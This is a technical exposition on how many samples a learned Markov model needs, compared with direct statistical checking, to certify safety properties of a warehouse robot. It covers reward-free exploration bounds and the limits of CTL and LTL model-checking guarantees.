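In *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, Kakade (2003) gives a full proof for processes with a fixed number of steps and calls the table "highly impoverished". By his analysis, an accurate table takes about S times as many samples. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal*, Agarwal, Kakade and Yang (2019) later showed that planning with a rough table makes the best possible use of the data, even when there are fewer samples than table entries.

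The replacement argument explains why this works. Take a property such as "no collision within ten steps", and let x(s′) be the true probability that the rest of the run satisfies it from state s′. If the model replaces the true table at one step, and the robot is in state s at that step, the property's probability changes by

Σ (P̂(s, s′) − P(s, s′)) · x(s′).

This is the only way the errors in the row affect the answer. The learned part of the sum, Σ P̂(s, s′) · x(s′), is the average of x over the sampled next states. Because the values of x lie between 0 and 1 and don't depend on the data, Hoeffding's inequality applies to this average just as it does to a single event, with no factor of S. Total variation, by contrast, measures the row's error on the x that makes it largest, and that x depends on the data.

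For example, suppose a row has 100 equally likely next states and the team has 74 samples of it. As with the 100-faced die, many outcomes never appear in the sample, and the learned row's total variation error is about 0.48 on average. Now suppose the chance of avoiding a collision is 0.9 from half of the next states and 0.7 from the other half. The true average is 0.8, and the learned row's average has a standard error of only about 0.012, because it depends only on the share of samples that land in the better half of the states, which is usually close to one half.

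To guarantee an answer within ε by this argument, the team needs the average to be accurate to within ε/H for every state and every number of remaining steps. That makes S × H averages, and the number of samples per row is

n ≥ ln(2SH/δ) · H² / (2ε²).

For the robot, this is about 212,000, compared with 1.54 million for the guarantee over all events. Both figures come from the crude argument in which the errors of all ten steps add up. The gap widens as the number of states grows:

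| States | Samples per row, one fixed property | Samples per row, every event |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 212,000 | 1.5 million |
| 1,000 | 258,000 | 14 million |
| 10,000 | 304,000 | 139 million |

The requirement for a fixed property is still far too high, because the errors at the ten steps can't all be large. Chen and colleagues show this for processes in which later rewards count for less. Their first bound assumes the worst case at every step and requires a number of samples per state that grows with the fourth power of the effective length of the process. By tracking how the uncertainty is spread over the steps, they reduce the growth to the third power.

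The probability that a run satisfies a yes-or-no property starts at p, changes as the run unfolds, and ends at 0 or 1. The variances of these changes add up to p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4 however many steps there are. So if many steps contribute uncertainty, each contributes only a little on average.

Suppose the team builds its table from m runs that start at the dock. To a first approximation, the variance of the model's answer is then at most p(1 − p)/m, which is the variance of the fraction of those runs that satisfy the property. So a table built from 738 runs should answer a fixed question about collisions roughly as well as counting does. Those runs contain 7,380 transitions, an average of 74 for each 100-entry row. A table accurate for every event would take about a million runs.

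The rough table also works for a list of properties. Kearns and Singh state that planning for L different reward functions multiplies the number of samples by only about log L, provided the functions are fixed before the data is collected. Kakade stresses this condition because he studies an algorithm that doesn't meet it. The algorithm explores an unknown process and repeatedly replans using the set of states it has already learned well. That set depends on the data, so he requires accuracy on every set that could arise. There are 2^S such sets, and the logarithm of 2^S is proportional to S, which restores the factor of S in the number of samples.

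## Where the two costs meet

The crossover is the number of properties at which separate checks need as many samples as a learned model that is accurate for every event. For the warehouse robot, the crossover is about 6,200 properties if the team draws fresh runs for each property, but it has more than 33,000 digits if the properties share runs. Both figures are for separate checks that must meet a uniform guarantee.

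### One row of the table

The simplest case is a single distribution, such as one row of the robot's transition table. It has S = 100 possible next states, and a property is a set of them. The required numbers of samples are:

| Method | Samples |
|---|---|
| Model accurate for every event | (S ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2ε²) |
| N properties, fresh samples for each | N · ln(2N/δ) / (2ε²) |
| N properties, shared samples | ln(2N/δ) / (2ε²) |

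All three formulas have the same denominator, so the crossover does not depend on ε. With δ = 0.05, the model's numerator is 72.3. The numerator for separate checks with fresh samples is 11 × ln 440 = 67.0 for eleven properties and 12 × ln 480 = 74.1 for twelve, so the model needs fewer samples from twelve properties on. At ε = 0.05, the model needs about 14,500 samples and twelve separate checks need about 14,800.

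With shared samples, the costs are equal when 2N = 2^S, or N = 2⁹⁹ (about 6 × 10²⁹). The row has 2¹⁰⁰ events, but an event and its opposite always have errors of the same size, so checking one event from each pair, 2⁹⁹ in all, covers every event. The model therefore never costs less than shared samples here.

The two methods give identical answers in this case. The learned row consists of the observed frequencies, so its probability for "somewhere in the loading bay" is the fraction of samples that landed there. If one team uses 2,120 samples to check 1,000 properties and another uses the same samples to fit the row, they get the same estimates and differ only in how many events they want the guarantee to cover.

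### Ten-step runs

For whole runs, the simple bound requires about 154 million transitions to make the table accurate for every event. The same number of transitions would make 15.4 million ten-step runs. With fresh runs, about 6,200 properties use them up, at roughly 2,480 runs each. With shared runs, the costs are equal when

ln(2N/δ) = S · H · (S ln 2 + ln(S/δ)) ≈ 76,900,

so N is about e^76,900.

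No one could write such a list, but it is still tiny compared with the number of events. There are 10²⁰ possible ten-step runs, and each set of runs is an event, so there are 2^(10²⁰) events, or about e^(7 × 10¹⁹). The model therefore catches up with shared samples long before the list contains every event, whereas for a single row it caught up only once the list contained them all.

The difference comes from the Markov assumption. Counting runs doesn't use it, so the union bound has to allow for error in every property on the list, as if each estimate could fail separately. With the assumption, the table's 100 × 99 = 9,900 independent entries determine the probability of every event, so once the rows are accurate enough, all of these probabilities are accurate, however many events there are. Without it, the team would need about 10²² runs to learn the distribution over runs directly, and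 the crossover would again be the complete list.

The same equation gives the crossover for other systems, with δ = 0.05 throughout:

| States | Steps | Crossover, fresh runs | Crossover, shared runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 140 | e^1,200 |
| 100 | 10 | 6,200 | e^76,900 |
| 100 | 20 | 11,800 | e^153,800 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 422,000 | e^7,030,000 |

With fresh runs, the crossover grows a little more slowly than S²H. The error ε cancels again, because both methods need runs in proportion to 1/ε². It does not cancel when the team only wants to confirm that a rare failure has probability below some small p. A separate check then needs runs in proportion to 1/p, while a model accurate to within p in total variation needs them in proportion to 1/p². With p = 0.0001, the crossover with fresh runs rises to about 19 million properties.

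These figures also depend on which bound the team uses for the model. The sharper bound, based on KL divergence, requires 28.6 million transitions, which lowers the crossover to about 1,300 properties with fresh runs and e^14,300 with shared runs. This bound also removes most of the dependence on H. The rough estimate of one million runs from the dock would lower the crossover further, to about 500 properties with fresh runs and e^5,000 with shared runs. The crossover for fresh runs is therefore uncertain by a factor of about ten, while the crossover for shared runs is always far more properties than a team could list.

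None of this applies to a model that only has to be accurate for the listed properties. Such a model needs about the same resources as the shared checks, however many properties are on the list.

The crossover with fresh runs matters in practice when properties cannot share runs, for instance because each has its own policy. Suppose the robot can choose among A = 4 actions, and the team wants to check one property under each of a list of fixed policies. The table now has 400 rows and takes about 626 million transitions to learn. Learning it starts to take less data than separate runs at about 23,000 policies.

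### Turning a safety property into a reward

The team may instead want to know the worst case, the highest collision probability any policy could produce. To measure that probability, the team first has to find the policy that produces it. Reinforcement learning theorists have studied how much data such a search takes, but they state their results in terms of rewards. A reward function assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each state, action and step. The value of a policy is its expected total reward over a run, and an ε-optimal policy has a value within ε of the highest possible.

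We can put a collision property in this form by treating a collision as permanent and giving a reward of 1 at the end of the run if the robot has collided, and 0 otherwise. A policy's value is then its collision probability, so the policy with the highest value is the one most likely to collide. For "reach the charger", the same construction finds the policy most likely to succeed. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2020) uses rewards like these for exploration. It gives a reward of 1 for being in a chosen state at a chosen step, so the best policy is the one most likely to be in that state at that step.

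Most of the theorems guarantee a good policy, but the safety team wants a collision probability. The team can estimate the policy's collision probability by running it another 738 times. If the policy is within 0.05 of the worst case and the estimate is within 0.05 of the policy's true probability, the worst case is at most 0.10 above the estimate. Some results are closer to what the team needs. Jin and colleagues also prove that their learned table gives accurate values for every policy and every reward at once, and *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) presents an algorithm that explores specifically to reduce the errors in those values.

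The theorems also cover harder problems than the robot's. They usually apply when the total reward in a run can be as high as H, while the total reward for a property is at most 1. Many also cover cases where the transition probabilities change at every step, which makes the table H times larger. Their bounds therefore contain more factors of H than a safety team needs.

### Exploring once for many properties

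Running a separate learning algorithm for each of N rewards takes N times as much data as running one for a single reward. Reusing the data from one reward for the others can fail. An algorithm that is learning the quickest route to the charger soon stops visiting places that are not on any good route. If the loading bay is one of them, its rows in the table stay inaccurate. This doesn't affect the answer about the charger, but it matters for collisions, because the policy most likely to cause one may go through the loading bay.

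Zhang, Ma and Singla (2020), in *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by ignoring rewards while they collect data. Their algorithm, UCBZero, keeps a score for every state, action and step, which measures how much there is still to learn from that point on. It works as follows:

1. Set every score to H, its highest useful value.
2. At each step of a run, take the action with the highest score and observe the next state.
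3. Move the score of that state and action towards the best score available at the next state plus a bonus. The bonus shrinks with the square root of the number of times the algorithm has tried this action in this state at this step.
4. After the last run, take each reward in turn and go through the stored data again in the original order, now adding the rewards and using a smaller bonus. This yields one policy per run, and the final policy picks one of them at random.

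A rarely tried action has a large bonus, and step 3 passes that bonus back to the states that lead to it. The algorithm therefore plans routes to places where it has little data. The bonus depends only on the number of visits, so the algorithm can compute it without any reward information.

The proof compares two errors. For each reward, the error in the estimated value is never larger than the corresponding exploration score, with high probability. When the scores at the start of the run are small on average, the policies for all N rewards must be good. The union bound over rewards puts log N inside the bonus, and the total comes to

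log N · H⁵SA / ε²

runs, apart from constants and other logarithms. Zhang and colleagues also show that the algorithm keeps visiting every state that any policy can reach. The guaranteed number of visits falls with the square of the highest probability of reaching the state.

One proof shows that the factor log N is unavoidable in its setting, but it relies on the learner having to estimate the rewards from samples, whereas the reward for a safety property is known exactly.

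Li, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, reduced H⁵ to H³ for small ε. They call exploration reward-agnostic when the data must serve a limited list of rewards, fixed independently of the data. In reward-free exploration, the data must serve every possible reward, including any an adversary picks after seeing the data. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a regulator who evaluates a system under several safety criteria after data collection ends.

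Li and colleagues show that one method can give either guarantee. It first estimates how often different policies visit each state, then designs a mixture of policies that covers the whole system well. It needs about H³SA/ε² runs for a list of rewards whose length is at most polynomial in S, A and H. If the same procedure continues to about H³S²A/ε² runs, its guarantee extends to every reward, so the extra factor of S is needed only for the wider guarantee.

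### Why every reward costs another factor of S

Jin and colleagues introduced reward-free exploration and were the first to show that the number of runs it needs grows with S². The first phase of their algorithm runs a standard learning algorithm once for every state and step, each time with a reward for reaching that state at that step. For the robot, this means 1,000 separate searches. The second phase repeatedly picks one of the resulting policies at random and runs it, then estimates a transition table from these runs. For small ε, the algorithm needs about H⁵S²A/ε² runs.

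The algorithm can leave some states unexplored. Jin and colleagues ignore any state that no policy can reach at a given step with probability above ε/(2SH²). With ε = 0.05, that threshold is 2.5 in a million for the robot. Errors in these states matter little, as with rare states under a fixed policy. But the threshold has to apply to the policy most likely to reach the state, because a state the robot rarely visits under its usual policy may be easy to reach under a dangerous one.

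They also proved that any algorithm needs at least about H²S²A/ε² runs. The proof starts with a system in which only one state has unknown transitions. Each action there leads to one of many end states with almost equal probabilities, but which end states are slightly more likely depends on the action. The reward depends on the end state. A learner can choose well for one reward if it knows each action's average reward, but to choose well for exponentially many rewards it has to know which end states each action makes more likely. This is as hard as learning the action's transition probabilities in total variation, which takes about S/ε² samples.

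Jin and colleagues get the second factor of S by placing about S of these uncertain states at the ends of a branching path. The learner knows the path and can steer to any of them, but each run reaches only one. Each state has A actions, so the learner has about S × A rows to learn, and each row takes S/ε² samples. Staying in an end state for many steps multiplies small differences in reward, which contributes the factor of H².

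Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, raised the lower bound to H³S²A/ε² for systems whose transition probabilities change from step to step. This matches the best algorithms up to logarithmic factors and confirms a conjecture by Li and colleagues. They let the learner wait at the start before entering the branching path. The unknown rows then depend on the time of arrival, so leaving at step 3 gives no information about the rows that apply after leaving at step 4. There are about SH uncertain situations instead of S, and each run still samples only one. The robot's transition probabilities do not change from step to step, so the earlier H² bound applies to it.

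### The crossover when policies differ

The costs now line up in the same way as for a single row. The table leaves out constants, other logarithms and terms that matter less as ε shrinks:

| What the data must cover | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| One reward | SAH³/ε² |
| N rewards, with separate data for each | N · SAH³/ε² |
| N rewards, with shared exploration | log N · SAH³/ε² |
| Every reward | S · SAH³/ε² |

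If each property is checked with separate data, covering every reward takes less data once N reaches about S, which is 100 properties for the robot. The crossover is this low because finding the worst policy for even one property can require exploring most of the system. If the checks share exploration, the crossover comes only when log N reaches S, which for the robot means e¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁴³ properties. These figures are only orders of magnitude because the table omits constants.

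Until recently, it was possible that a better algorithm would avoid the log N when the rewards are known in advance. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, largely ruled this out. They proved that in the worst case, M known rewards require at least about

SAH³ · min{S, log M} / ε²

runs, provided M is larger than roughly the square of SHA². The minimum in this formula is the crossover itself. The cost rises with log M until log M reaches S, and then stops.

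Their proof of the limit uses the same system, with a waiting state and a branching path, and lets each unknown row be any one of L possible distributions. Together, good policies for all the rewards reveal the true distribution in every row. There are about SHA rows, so the learner must gather roughly SHA · log L units of information. The distributions are so similar that each run provides only about ε²/H² of a unit, so the learner needs about SAH³ · log L/ε² runs. Adding rewards to the list increases the number of distributions the learner has to tell apart, but on S outcomes only about e^S distributions can be different enough to matter, so log L cannot grow much beyond S.

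Chen and Zhang also give an algorithm that matches this bound, up to logarithms, as long as log M is at most about S. It keeps one transition table for all the rewards. For each run, it picks a reward at random and follows the policy that currently looks best for that reward. From time to time, it compares an optimistic estimate for each reward with a cautious one based on fresh runs. If the two are far apart for some reward, it picks that reward more often, so more runs go to the properties with the most uncertain answers.

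In a small test with 10 states, 5 actions and 6 steps, the algorithm needed about 1,240 runs for 4 rewards and 3,153 for 128 to bring the error for the worst reward down to 0.1 on average. That is 2.5 times as many runs for 32 times as many rewards, slightly less growth than log M would suggest. The test is far below the crossover at about 22,000 rewards, where log M reaches 10. It also used randomly generated systems, which may be easier than the worst case in the proof.

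### When the factor of S is a real saving

The terms missing from the table can cancel the advantage of a short list. The full bound of Li and colleagues for reward-agnostic exploration is

H³SA/ε² + H⁶S⁴A⁴/ε.

The second term grows more slowly as ε shrinks, so theorists call it a lower-order term. But for the robot with A = 4 and ε = 0.05, the second term is about 5 × 10¹⁷, while the first is 1.6 × 10⁸. Ridel and Cohen reduced the second term to H⁴S²A/ε by replacing many separate searches with one algorithm that collects data continuously. The algorithm assigns a reward for visiting each state and action, and lowers that reward as the visits add up.

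Even the smaller term comes to 8 × 10⁹ runs for the robot, which is fifty times the leading term and half of the 1.6 × 10¹⁰ runs needed to cover every reward. It falls below the leading term only when ε is less than 1/(SH), or 0.001. At an accuracy of 0.05, the team therefore has little reason under this theorem to settle for a limited list. These figures omit constants and logarithms, so they are useful only for comparing the bounds.

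Chen and Zhang's bound has no such term. For 1,000 properties, log M is about 7, compared with S = 100, so covering a list should take about one-fourteenth as many runs as covering every reward. The algorithm needs the list before exploration starts, because it uses the rewards to choose where to explore. Chen and Zhang leave open whether an algorithm without the list could do as well.

The team should need far fewer than 1.6 × 10¹⁰ runs, because the total reward for each of its properties is at most 1 and its transition probabilities stay the same from step to step. Ridel and Cohen cite a 2021 algorithm by Zhang, Du and Ji for this easier case. With ε measured as an error in probability, the algorithm needs about S²A/ε² runs, or 16 million for the robot. This is close to the earlier rough estimate for a fixed policy, S²/(4ε²), multiplied by A because there are A times as many rows.

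### Data that someone else collected

Sometimes the team cannot choose where the robot goes and has only records of past runs. Yin and Wang (2021), in *Optimal Uniform OPE and Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, study this case for transition probabilities that stay the same at every step. They estimate a table from the records and compute the best policy for each reward from it. The number of recorded runs they need is about

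H² · log K / (d ε²) for K rewards fixed in advance, and

H² · S / (d ε²) for every reward.

Here d is the share of steps that the recorded policy spends on its least common state-action pair. The contrast between log K and S is the same as with active exploration, and so is the crossover, but both bounds also grow in proportion to 1/d. If the records cover every pair, d is at most 1/(SA), and it can be much smaller. For example, if the robot made a particular turn only once in 100,000 steps, both bounds include a factor of 100,000. The records must also include every state that some policy could reach.

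Yin and Wang also found that the factor of S can return with only one reward. They prove that any method based on a learned table needs at least about H²S/(dε²) runs to give accurate collision probabilities for every policy at once. A two-step example shows why. After the first step, the robot is in one of S states, and in each of them the policy can choose an action with reward 1 or an action with reward 0. For any set of these states, some policy therefore receives reward 1 exactly when the robot lands in that set. Accuracy for all policies then requires accurate probabilities for all 2^S sets in the first row of the table.

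Finding the worst policy takes fewer runs than estimating the risk under every policy. The team needs accurate values only for the policies that look most dangerous in the learned table, and Yin and Wang show that this takes about H²/(dε²) runs when ε is small, with no factor of S. A safety team can therefore use a rough table to find out how bad a collision risk could get, but to publish the risk under every policy an operator might choose, it needs a table about as accurate as one that covers every property.

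## Which families of temporal formulas one model can cover

All the robot's properties so far have had a deadline of ten steps. Many safety requirements have no deadline, such as the requirement that the robot never collide, however long it runs. Engineers write such requirements in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. A temporal logic contains infinitely many formulas, and the team may want one learned model that gives the right probability for all of them. This is possible for one of the two standard logics if the team knows something about the system beforehand, but no amount of data is enough for the other.

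### Two temporal logics

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes a single run. Its main operators are X ("at the next step"), F ("now or at some later step"), G ("at every step") and U ("until"), and a formula can nest them freely. For example, the safety formula G ¬collision means that the robot never collides.

Computation tree logic (CTL) describes a state by what could happen from it. Each temporal operator comes with an A ("on every possible run") or an E ("on some possible run"). For instance, EF charger is true in a state if the robot could reach the charger from there, however unlikely that is. Whether a CTL formula is true in a state depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are.

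Adding one more temporal operator on the outside introduces probabilities. The safety formula G (EF charger) means that the robot never enters a state from which it cannot reach the charger, and a run satisfies it with some probability. Bazille, Genest and colleagues (2020) study how much data a model needs to get all such probabilities right in *Global PAC Bounds for Learning Discrete Time Markov Chains*.

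The two logics differ in how much of a run's history a formula can describe. The LTL formula G (loaded → X ¬bay) means that whenever the robot is loaded, its next state is outside the loading bay. The closest CTL version, G (loaded → AX ¬bay), is stricter because a run violates it as soon as the robot is loaded and could enter the bay next, even if it goes elsewhere.

### One property: the model costs nothing extra

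Bazille and colleagues begin with a time-to-failure property, the probability that a system that has left its initial state fails before returning to it. They record traces that start at the initial state and end at the first return or failure, then estimate each transition probability by its observed frequency. The failure probability in the resulting model exactly equals the fraction of traces that end in failure.

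For example, suppose ten traces of the robot contain these transitions:

| From | To | Times observed |
|---|---|---|
| Dock | Aisle | 10 |
| Aisle | Dock | 8 |
| Aisle | Jam | 4 |
| Jam | Aisle | 2 |
| Jam | Collision | 2 |

Two of the ten traces end in a collision, so counting gives 0.2. In the learned table, the robot goes from the aisle to a jam with probability 4/12 = 1/3, and from a jam to a collision or back to the aisle with probability 1/2 each. If x is the probability of a collision from the aisle, then

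x = 1/3 × (1/2 + 1/2 · x),

which gives x = 0.2 again.

The learned model always predicts the same share of collisions as the records show. Every recorded visit to a state either starts a trace or follows a recorded transition into that state, so the average visit counts in the records satisfy the same equations as the expected visit counts in the model. These equations have only one solution, so the two sets of counts are equal, and the shares of collisions are too.

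The exact match between the model and the records holds only for properties that end the trace. For example, the learned model gives a probability of 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 that the robot collides the first time it jams. The share in the records could be 0, 0.1 or 0.2, depending on how many of the robots that collided had been through an earlier jam, which the table doesn't show.

Since the two answers are equal, the model needs as many runs as statistical checking. Bazille and colleagues use Chen's stopping rule. Its confidence level rests on numerical tests when the probability is near 1/2, but a fixed sample of 738 runs would give the robot team a proved guarantee. The number of runs doesn't depend on the size of the system. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, Massart's bound requires only 506 runs, averaging 43 steps, for a benchmark system with 10 billion states. Another benchmark, with more than a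 quadrillion states, needs about 38,000 runs because its property has probability 1/2. The learned models contain only the states that the runs visited, which is enough for the one property.

### Every CTL formula: the conditioning bound

To cover all of CTL, Bazille and colleagues assume that the team knows which transitions are possible, though not how likely they are. This is often reasonable for a system's designers, who may know that a part can fail without knowing how often. The learned model has to contain the same possible transitions as the real system. Its error on the property "the robot eventually reaches state s" is then less than

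ℓ · η / Cond.

The terms have the following meanings:

- η limits the error in each row of the table. The absolute errors in a row must add up to at most η, so the row's total variation error is at most η/2.
- A state is undecided if it is not s but the robot can still reach s from it.
- Cond, the conditioning, is the probability that the robot leaves the undecided states within ℓ steps, starting from the undecided state where this is least likely.
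- ℓ is the smallest number of steps for which that probability is above zero.

The proof extends the earlier replacement argument to runs without a deadline. Over ℓ steps, the errors in the rows can change the answer by at most ℓη. After that, the run is still undecided with probability at most 1 − Cond, and only in that case can errors in the next ℓ steps matter. Adding up all the blocks of ℓ steps gives

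ℓη · (1 + (1 − Cond) + (1 − Cond)² + …) = ℓη / Cond.

Bazille and colleagues illustrate the bound with three states, which we can call Waiting, Charger and Breakdown. At each step, a waiting robot moves to the charger with probability τ, breaks down with probability τ, and otherwise keeps waiting. It never leaves the other two states. The true probability of reaching the charger is therefore 1/2. Suppose the learned model has τ − η/2 for the charger and τ + η/2 for a breakdown. Its answer is

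(τ − η/2) / 2τ = 1/2 − η/(4τ).

Waiting is the only undecided state, and the robot leaves it in one step with probability 2τ. So ℓ = 1, Cond = 2τ, and the bound is η/(2τ), twice the actual error. Measuring the row error in total variation would remove the factor of two.

The same small errors in the table can be harmless or disastrous, depending on τ. Suppose both entries are wrong by 0.0009, so that η = 0.0018:

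| τ | True probability | In the learned model | Error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.455 | 0.045 | 0.09 |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.9 |

When τ is small, the robot waits for a long time, and the answer depends on the ratio between two small probabilities.

The data can also easily miss a rare transition altogether. With τ = 0.001, there is about an 82% chance that the robot is still waiting after 100 steps. In a model based on observed frequencies, the robot would then wait forever. Laplace smoothing avoids this by adding a small amount to the count of every possible transition, so that none has probability zero. But smoothing can't recover the transitions' relative probabilities. If neither reaching the charger nor breaking down appears in the data, a smoothed model gives them equal chances, even if the robot is nine times as likely to reach the charger.

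The team therefore has to keep sampling until the rows are accurate enough given the conditioning. The true conditioning is unknown, but the bound also holds with the learned model's conditioning in its place. The algorithm computes the largest value of ℓ/Cond over all possible sets of target states, and the number of visits it requires to each state grows with the square of that value.

This can take a lot of data. With τ = 0.001, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the rule requires about 14 million visits to Waiting. Direct counting would need 185 runs of about 500 steps each, or about 92,500 steps in total. The number of steps needed for direct counting grows with 1/τ, because the robot has to wait longer, while the algorithm's requirement grows with 1/τ².

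### Why CTL is a small family

CTL has infinitely many formulas, but on a system with a fixed number of states they describe only finitely many events. Once the team knows which transitions are possible, it can work out which states satisfy the inner formulas. Bazille and colleagues use this to reduce the formulas to the form "the robot stays in a set of states S₁ until it reaches a set S₂". Each state belongs to S₂, only to S₁, or to neither, so the robot's 100 states allow at most 3¹⁰⁰ such events, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Formulas about the next step add at most 2¹⁰⁰ more.

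This list exists before the team collects any data, so the union bound applies. With ε = δ = 0.05, the number of shared runs needed to cover the whole list is

k ≥ ln(2 · 3¹⁰⁰ / 0.05) / 0.005 ≈ 22,700.

The team could therefore cover all of CTL by counting, with about eleven times as many runs as for 1,000 properties. Each run would have to continue until it settles every formula. That happens once the robot has entered a group of states it can't leave and visited all of them, which may take a long time. As in the three-state example, a slow system requires longer runs but not more of them.

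This argument doesn't cover PCTL, a popular extension that allows probability thresholds inside formulas, as in the earlier example of reaching a state from which the robot would reach the charger with probability at least 0.9. If a state's true probability is exactly 0.9 and the learned model's estimate is 0.8999, the state no longer meets the threshold, and the probability of the whole formula can drop from 1 to 0. Bazille and colleagues leave out PCTL for this reason.

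### The cost in five small systems

Bazille and colleagues compared the cost of one time-to-failure property with the cost of all CTL formulas on five systems, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. Systems 3 and 5 are networks in which every state leads to every state, including itself, with equal probability. System 4 models nine components that fail and undergo repair. The table gives the average number of observed transitions:

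| System | States | One property | All of CTL | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 191 | 1,463 | 7.7 |
| 2 | 3 | 991 | 4,159 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 30 | 2,753 | 8,404 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 64 | 1,386 | 1,872,863 | 1,351 |
| 5 | 200 | 18,335 | 79,823 | 4.4 |

Bazille and colleagues put the ratio at "4.3 to 7" for the systems other than System 4, although their counts give a range of 3.1 to 7.7. The figures are averages over 100 repetitions, except for the CTL algorithm on System 4, which they ran only once because it took so long. The ratio is high for System 1 partly because each of its time-to-failure traces has only two steps.

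System 4 takes 1.9 million observations because the algorithm needs many visits to the state where all nine components have failed, which almost never occurs. Bazille and colleagues explain that some questions concern what happens after such a failure. For formulas about runs from the initial state, however, that state's row of the transition matrix hardly matters, because the system almost never gets there. Most of the observations therefore go toward making every row accurate, which a guarantee for runs from the initial state does not require.

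Bazille and colleagues checked the confidence level by repeating the procedure 1,000 times on each of Systems 1 and 2. The model's time-to-failure probability was within 0.1 of the true one in 999 repetitions on System 1 and 995 on System 2. This supports a pointwise guarantee for that property. To test the uniform guarantee, they would have had to find the largest error over all CTL formulas in each repetition.

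### Two gaps in the CTL guarantee

The low ratios for Systems 3 and 5 depend on a step missing from the published proof. The bound ℓη/Cond requires the sum of the errors in each row to be at most η. The stopping rule only limits the largest single error in the row, but the proof applies the same limit to the sum.

This does no harm when a state has only two or three possible next states. The total variation error of its row then equals the largest single error, and the bound is loose by a factor of two, which makes up the difference. But suppose a state has 200 equally likely next states and the team has observed 200 visits to it. The expected sum of the absolute errors is then about 0.73, even though no single entry is likely to be off by more than 0.03.

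System 5 has rows like this. The algorithm ends each trace when a state repeats, which takes about 17 steps on average in this system. The 79,823 observations therefore come from about 4,600 traces, with about 380 visits to each state other than the initial one. With that many visits, a row's errors are expected to sum to about 0.57, but the proof requires a sum of at most about 0.1.

Perez and colleagues include the missing step in a similar proof, where they multiply the largest error in a row by the number of states. The earlier union bound over all sets of next states also fixes the proof and requires fewer visits. To keep the sum of the errors in every row of System 5 to at most 0.1, it requires about 29,400 visits per state, or 5.9 million in all. That is about 320 times as many as for one property, compared with 4.4 times in the experiment.

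The refined conditioning used in the experiment also fails for some "until" formulas, because it ignores states from which the system is certain to reach the target. Ignoring them is sound for formulas like "the robot eventually reaches the charger", which have probability 1 from those states in both the real system and the model. But suppose that in the three-state example, the robot goes back to Waiting after it charges or breaks down. It is then certain to reach the charger eventually, so the refined conditioning ignores every state. Yet with τ = 0.001 and the same errors as before, the probability that the robot reaches the charger without breaking down first is still 0.5 in the real system and 0.05 in the model.

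The same is true of Systems 3 and 5, because each of their states is certain to reach every other. The original conditioning avoids this flaw, but Bazille and colleagues report that it gave a factor of more than 20 on the systems they tested. The number of required visits grows with the square of this factor, so using the original conditioning would have taken hundreds of times as many observations.

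Despite both gaps, the learned models may still have given correct answers, because errors in different rows often cancel, as they do for a single property. But the proof does not establish the guarantee for rows with many next states, and the ratio of 4.3 to 7 may greatly understate what a proved guarantee for all of CTL would require.

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks Against Group Fairness* (2021) later used the theorem's stopping rule with the conditioning factor set to 1, on the grounds that the factor only accounts for errors caused by Laplace smoothing, which the paper does not use. This is a mistake, because the factor describes how the system magnifies any error in its transition probabilities. The learned model in the three-state example could be wrong by 0.45 even without smoothing.

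### Every LTL formula: why no learner succeeds

Bazille and colleagues prove that no learning method can guarantee a model that is accurate for all LTL formulas. However many observations the model is learned from, it fails on some formulas even if only one of its transition probabilities is slightly wrong.

For example, suppose a model learned from 2,500 tosses of a fair coin gives heads a probability of 0.51. This is a typical error, since the standard error is 0.01. LTL can express "at least 50.5% of the first k tosses are heads" for any k by listing all the sequences of k tosses with enough heads, although the formula becomes enormous.

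| Tosses k | True probability | In the learned model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| 1,000 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| 10,000 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| 100,000 | 0.0008 | 0.9992 |

As k grows, the share of heads settles near 0.5 for the real coin and near 0.51 in the model. A long enough formula can therefore be almost certainly true for one and almost certainly false for the other. More data would bring the model closer to 0.5, but as long as any error remains, the same will happen with an even longer formula.

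A learned model can be badly wrong even about a formula chosen without seeing the model. Someone who knows only that the learner will see 2,500 tosses can choose in advance the formula "the share of heads in the first k tosses differs from one half by more than 0.001". For a large enough k, the formula's true probability is close to 0, but the learned model will give a probability close to 1 unless its estimate is within 0.001 of one half, which has only about an 8% chance. So even a pointwise guarantee fails if the team must fix the amount of data before someone chooses the formula.

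Counting avoids this difficulty for any one of these formulas. The team can estimate the formula's probability to within 0.05 from 738 runs of k tosses each. The number of tosses therefore grows with k, whereas the learned model's estimates for all the formulas are based on the same 2,500 tosses.

CTL avoids the problem because its formulas cannot express counting. On the two-state system for the coin, "heads until tails" is about as complicated as a CTL event can be. A CTL formula can be as long as an LTL formula, but it describes one of a limited number of events.

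### What a limit on LTL restores

If the first H steps always determine whether each formula holds, the earlier bounds on total variation apply. For the coin, the KL argument limits the error over k tosses to about 0.01 · √k. The model that gives heads a probability of 0.51 is therefore accurate to within 0.05 for every LTL formula about the first 25 tosses. To guarantee the same accuracy for formulas about the first 10,000 tosses, the estimate of the probability of heads would have to be about twenty times as accurate, which takes 400 times as much data.

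LTL can describe any set of runs of bounded length by listing them, so a guarantee for all ten-step LTL formulas needs as many transitions as a guarantee for every event on ten-step runs. For the robot, the sharper bound required 28.6 million transitions.

Limiting formula length restricts the family much more. If the team allows up to 20 symbols, chosen from 100 state names and ten logical symbols, there are only about 110²⁰ formulas, and the union bound requires about 19,500 shared runs. The number of runs grows in proportion to the permitted length.

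Short formulas can still have no deadline. To tell when a run is long enough to decide whether such a formula holds on it, the team again needs information beyond the runs, such as a list of the possible transitions or the lower limit on transition probabilities that Daca and colleagues use.

### One LTL formula at a time

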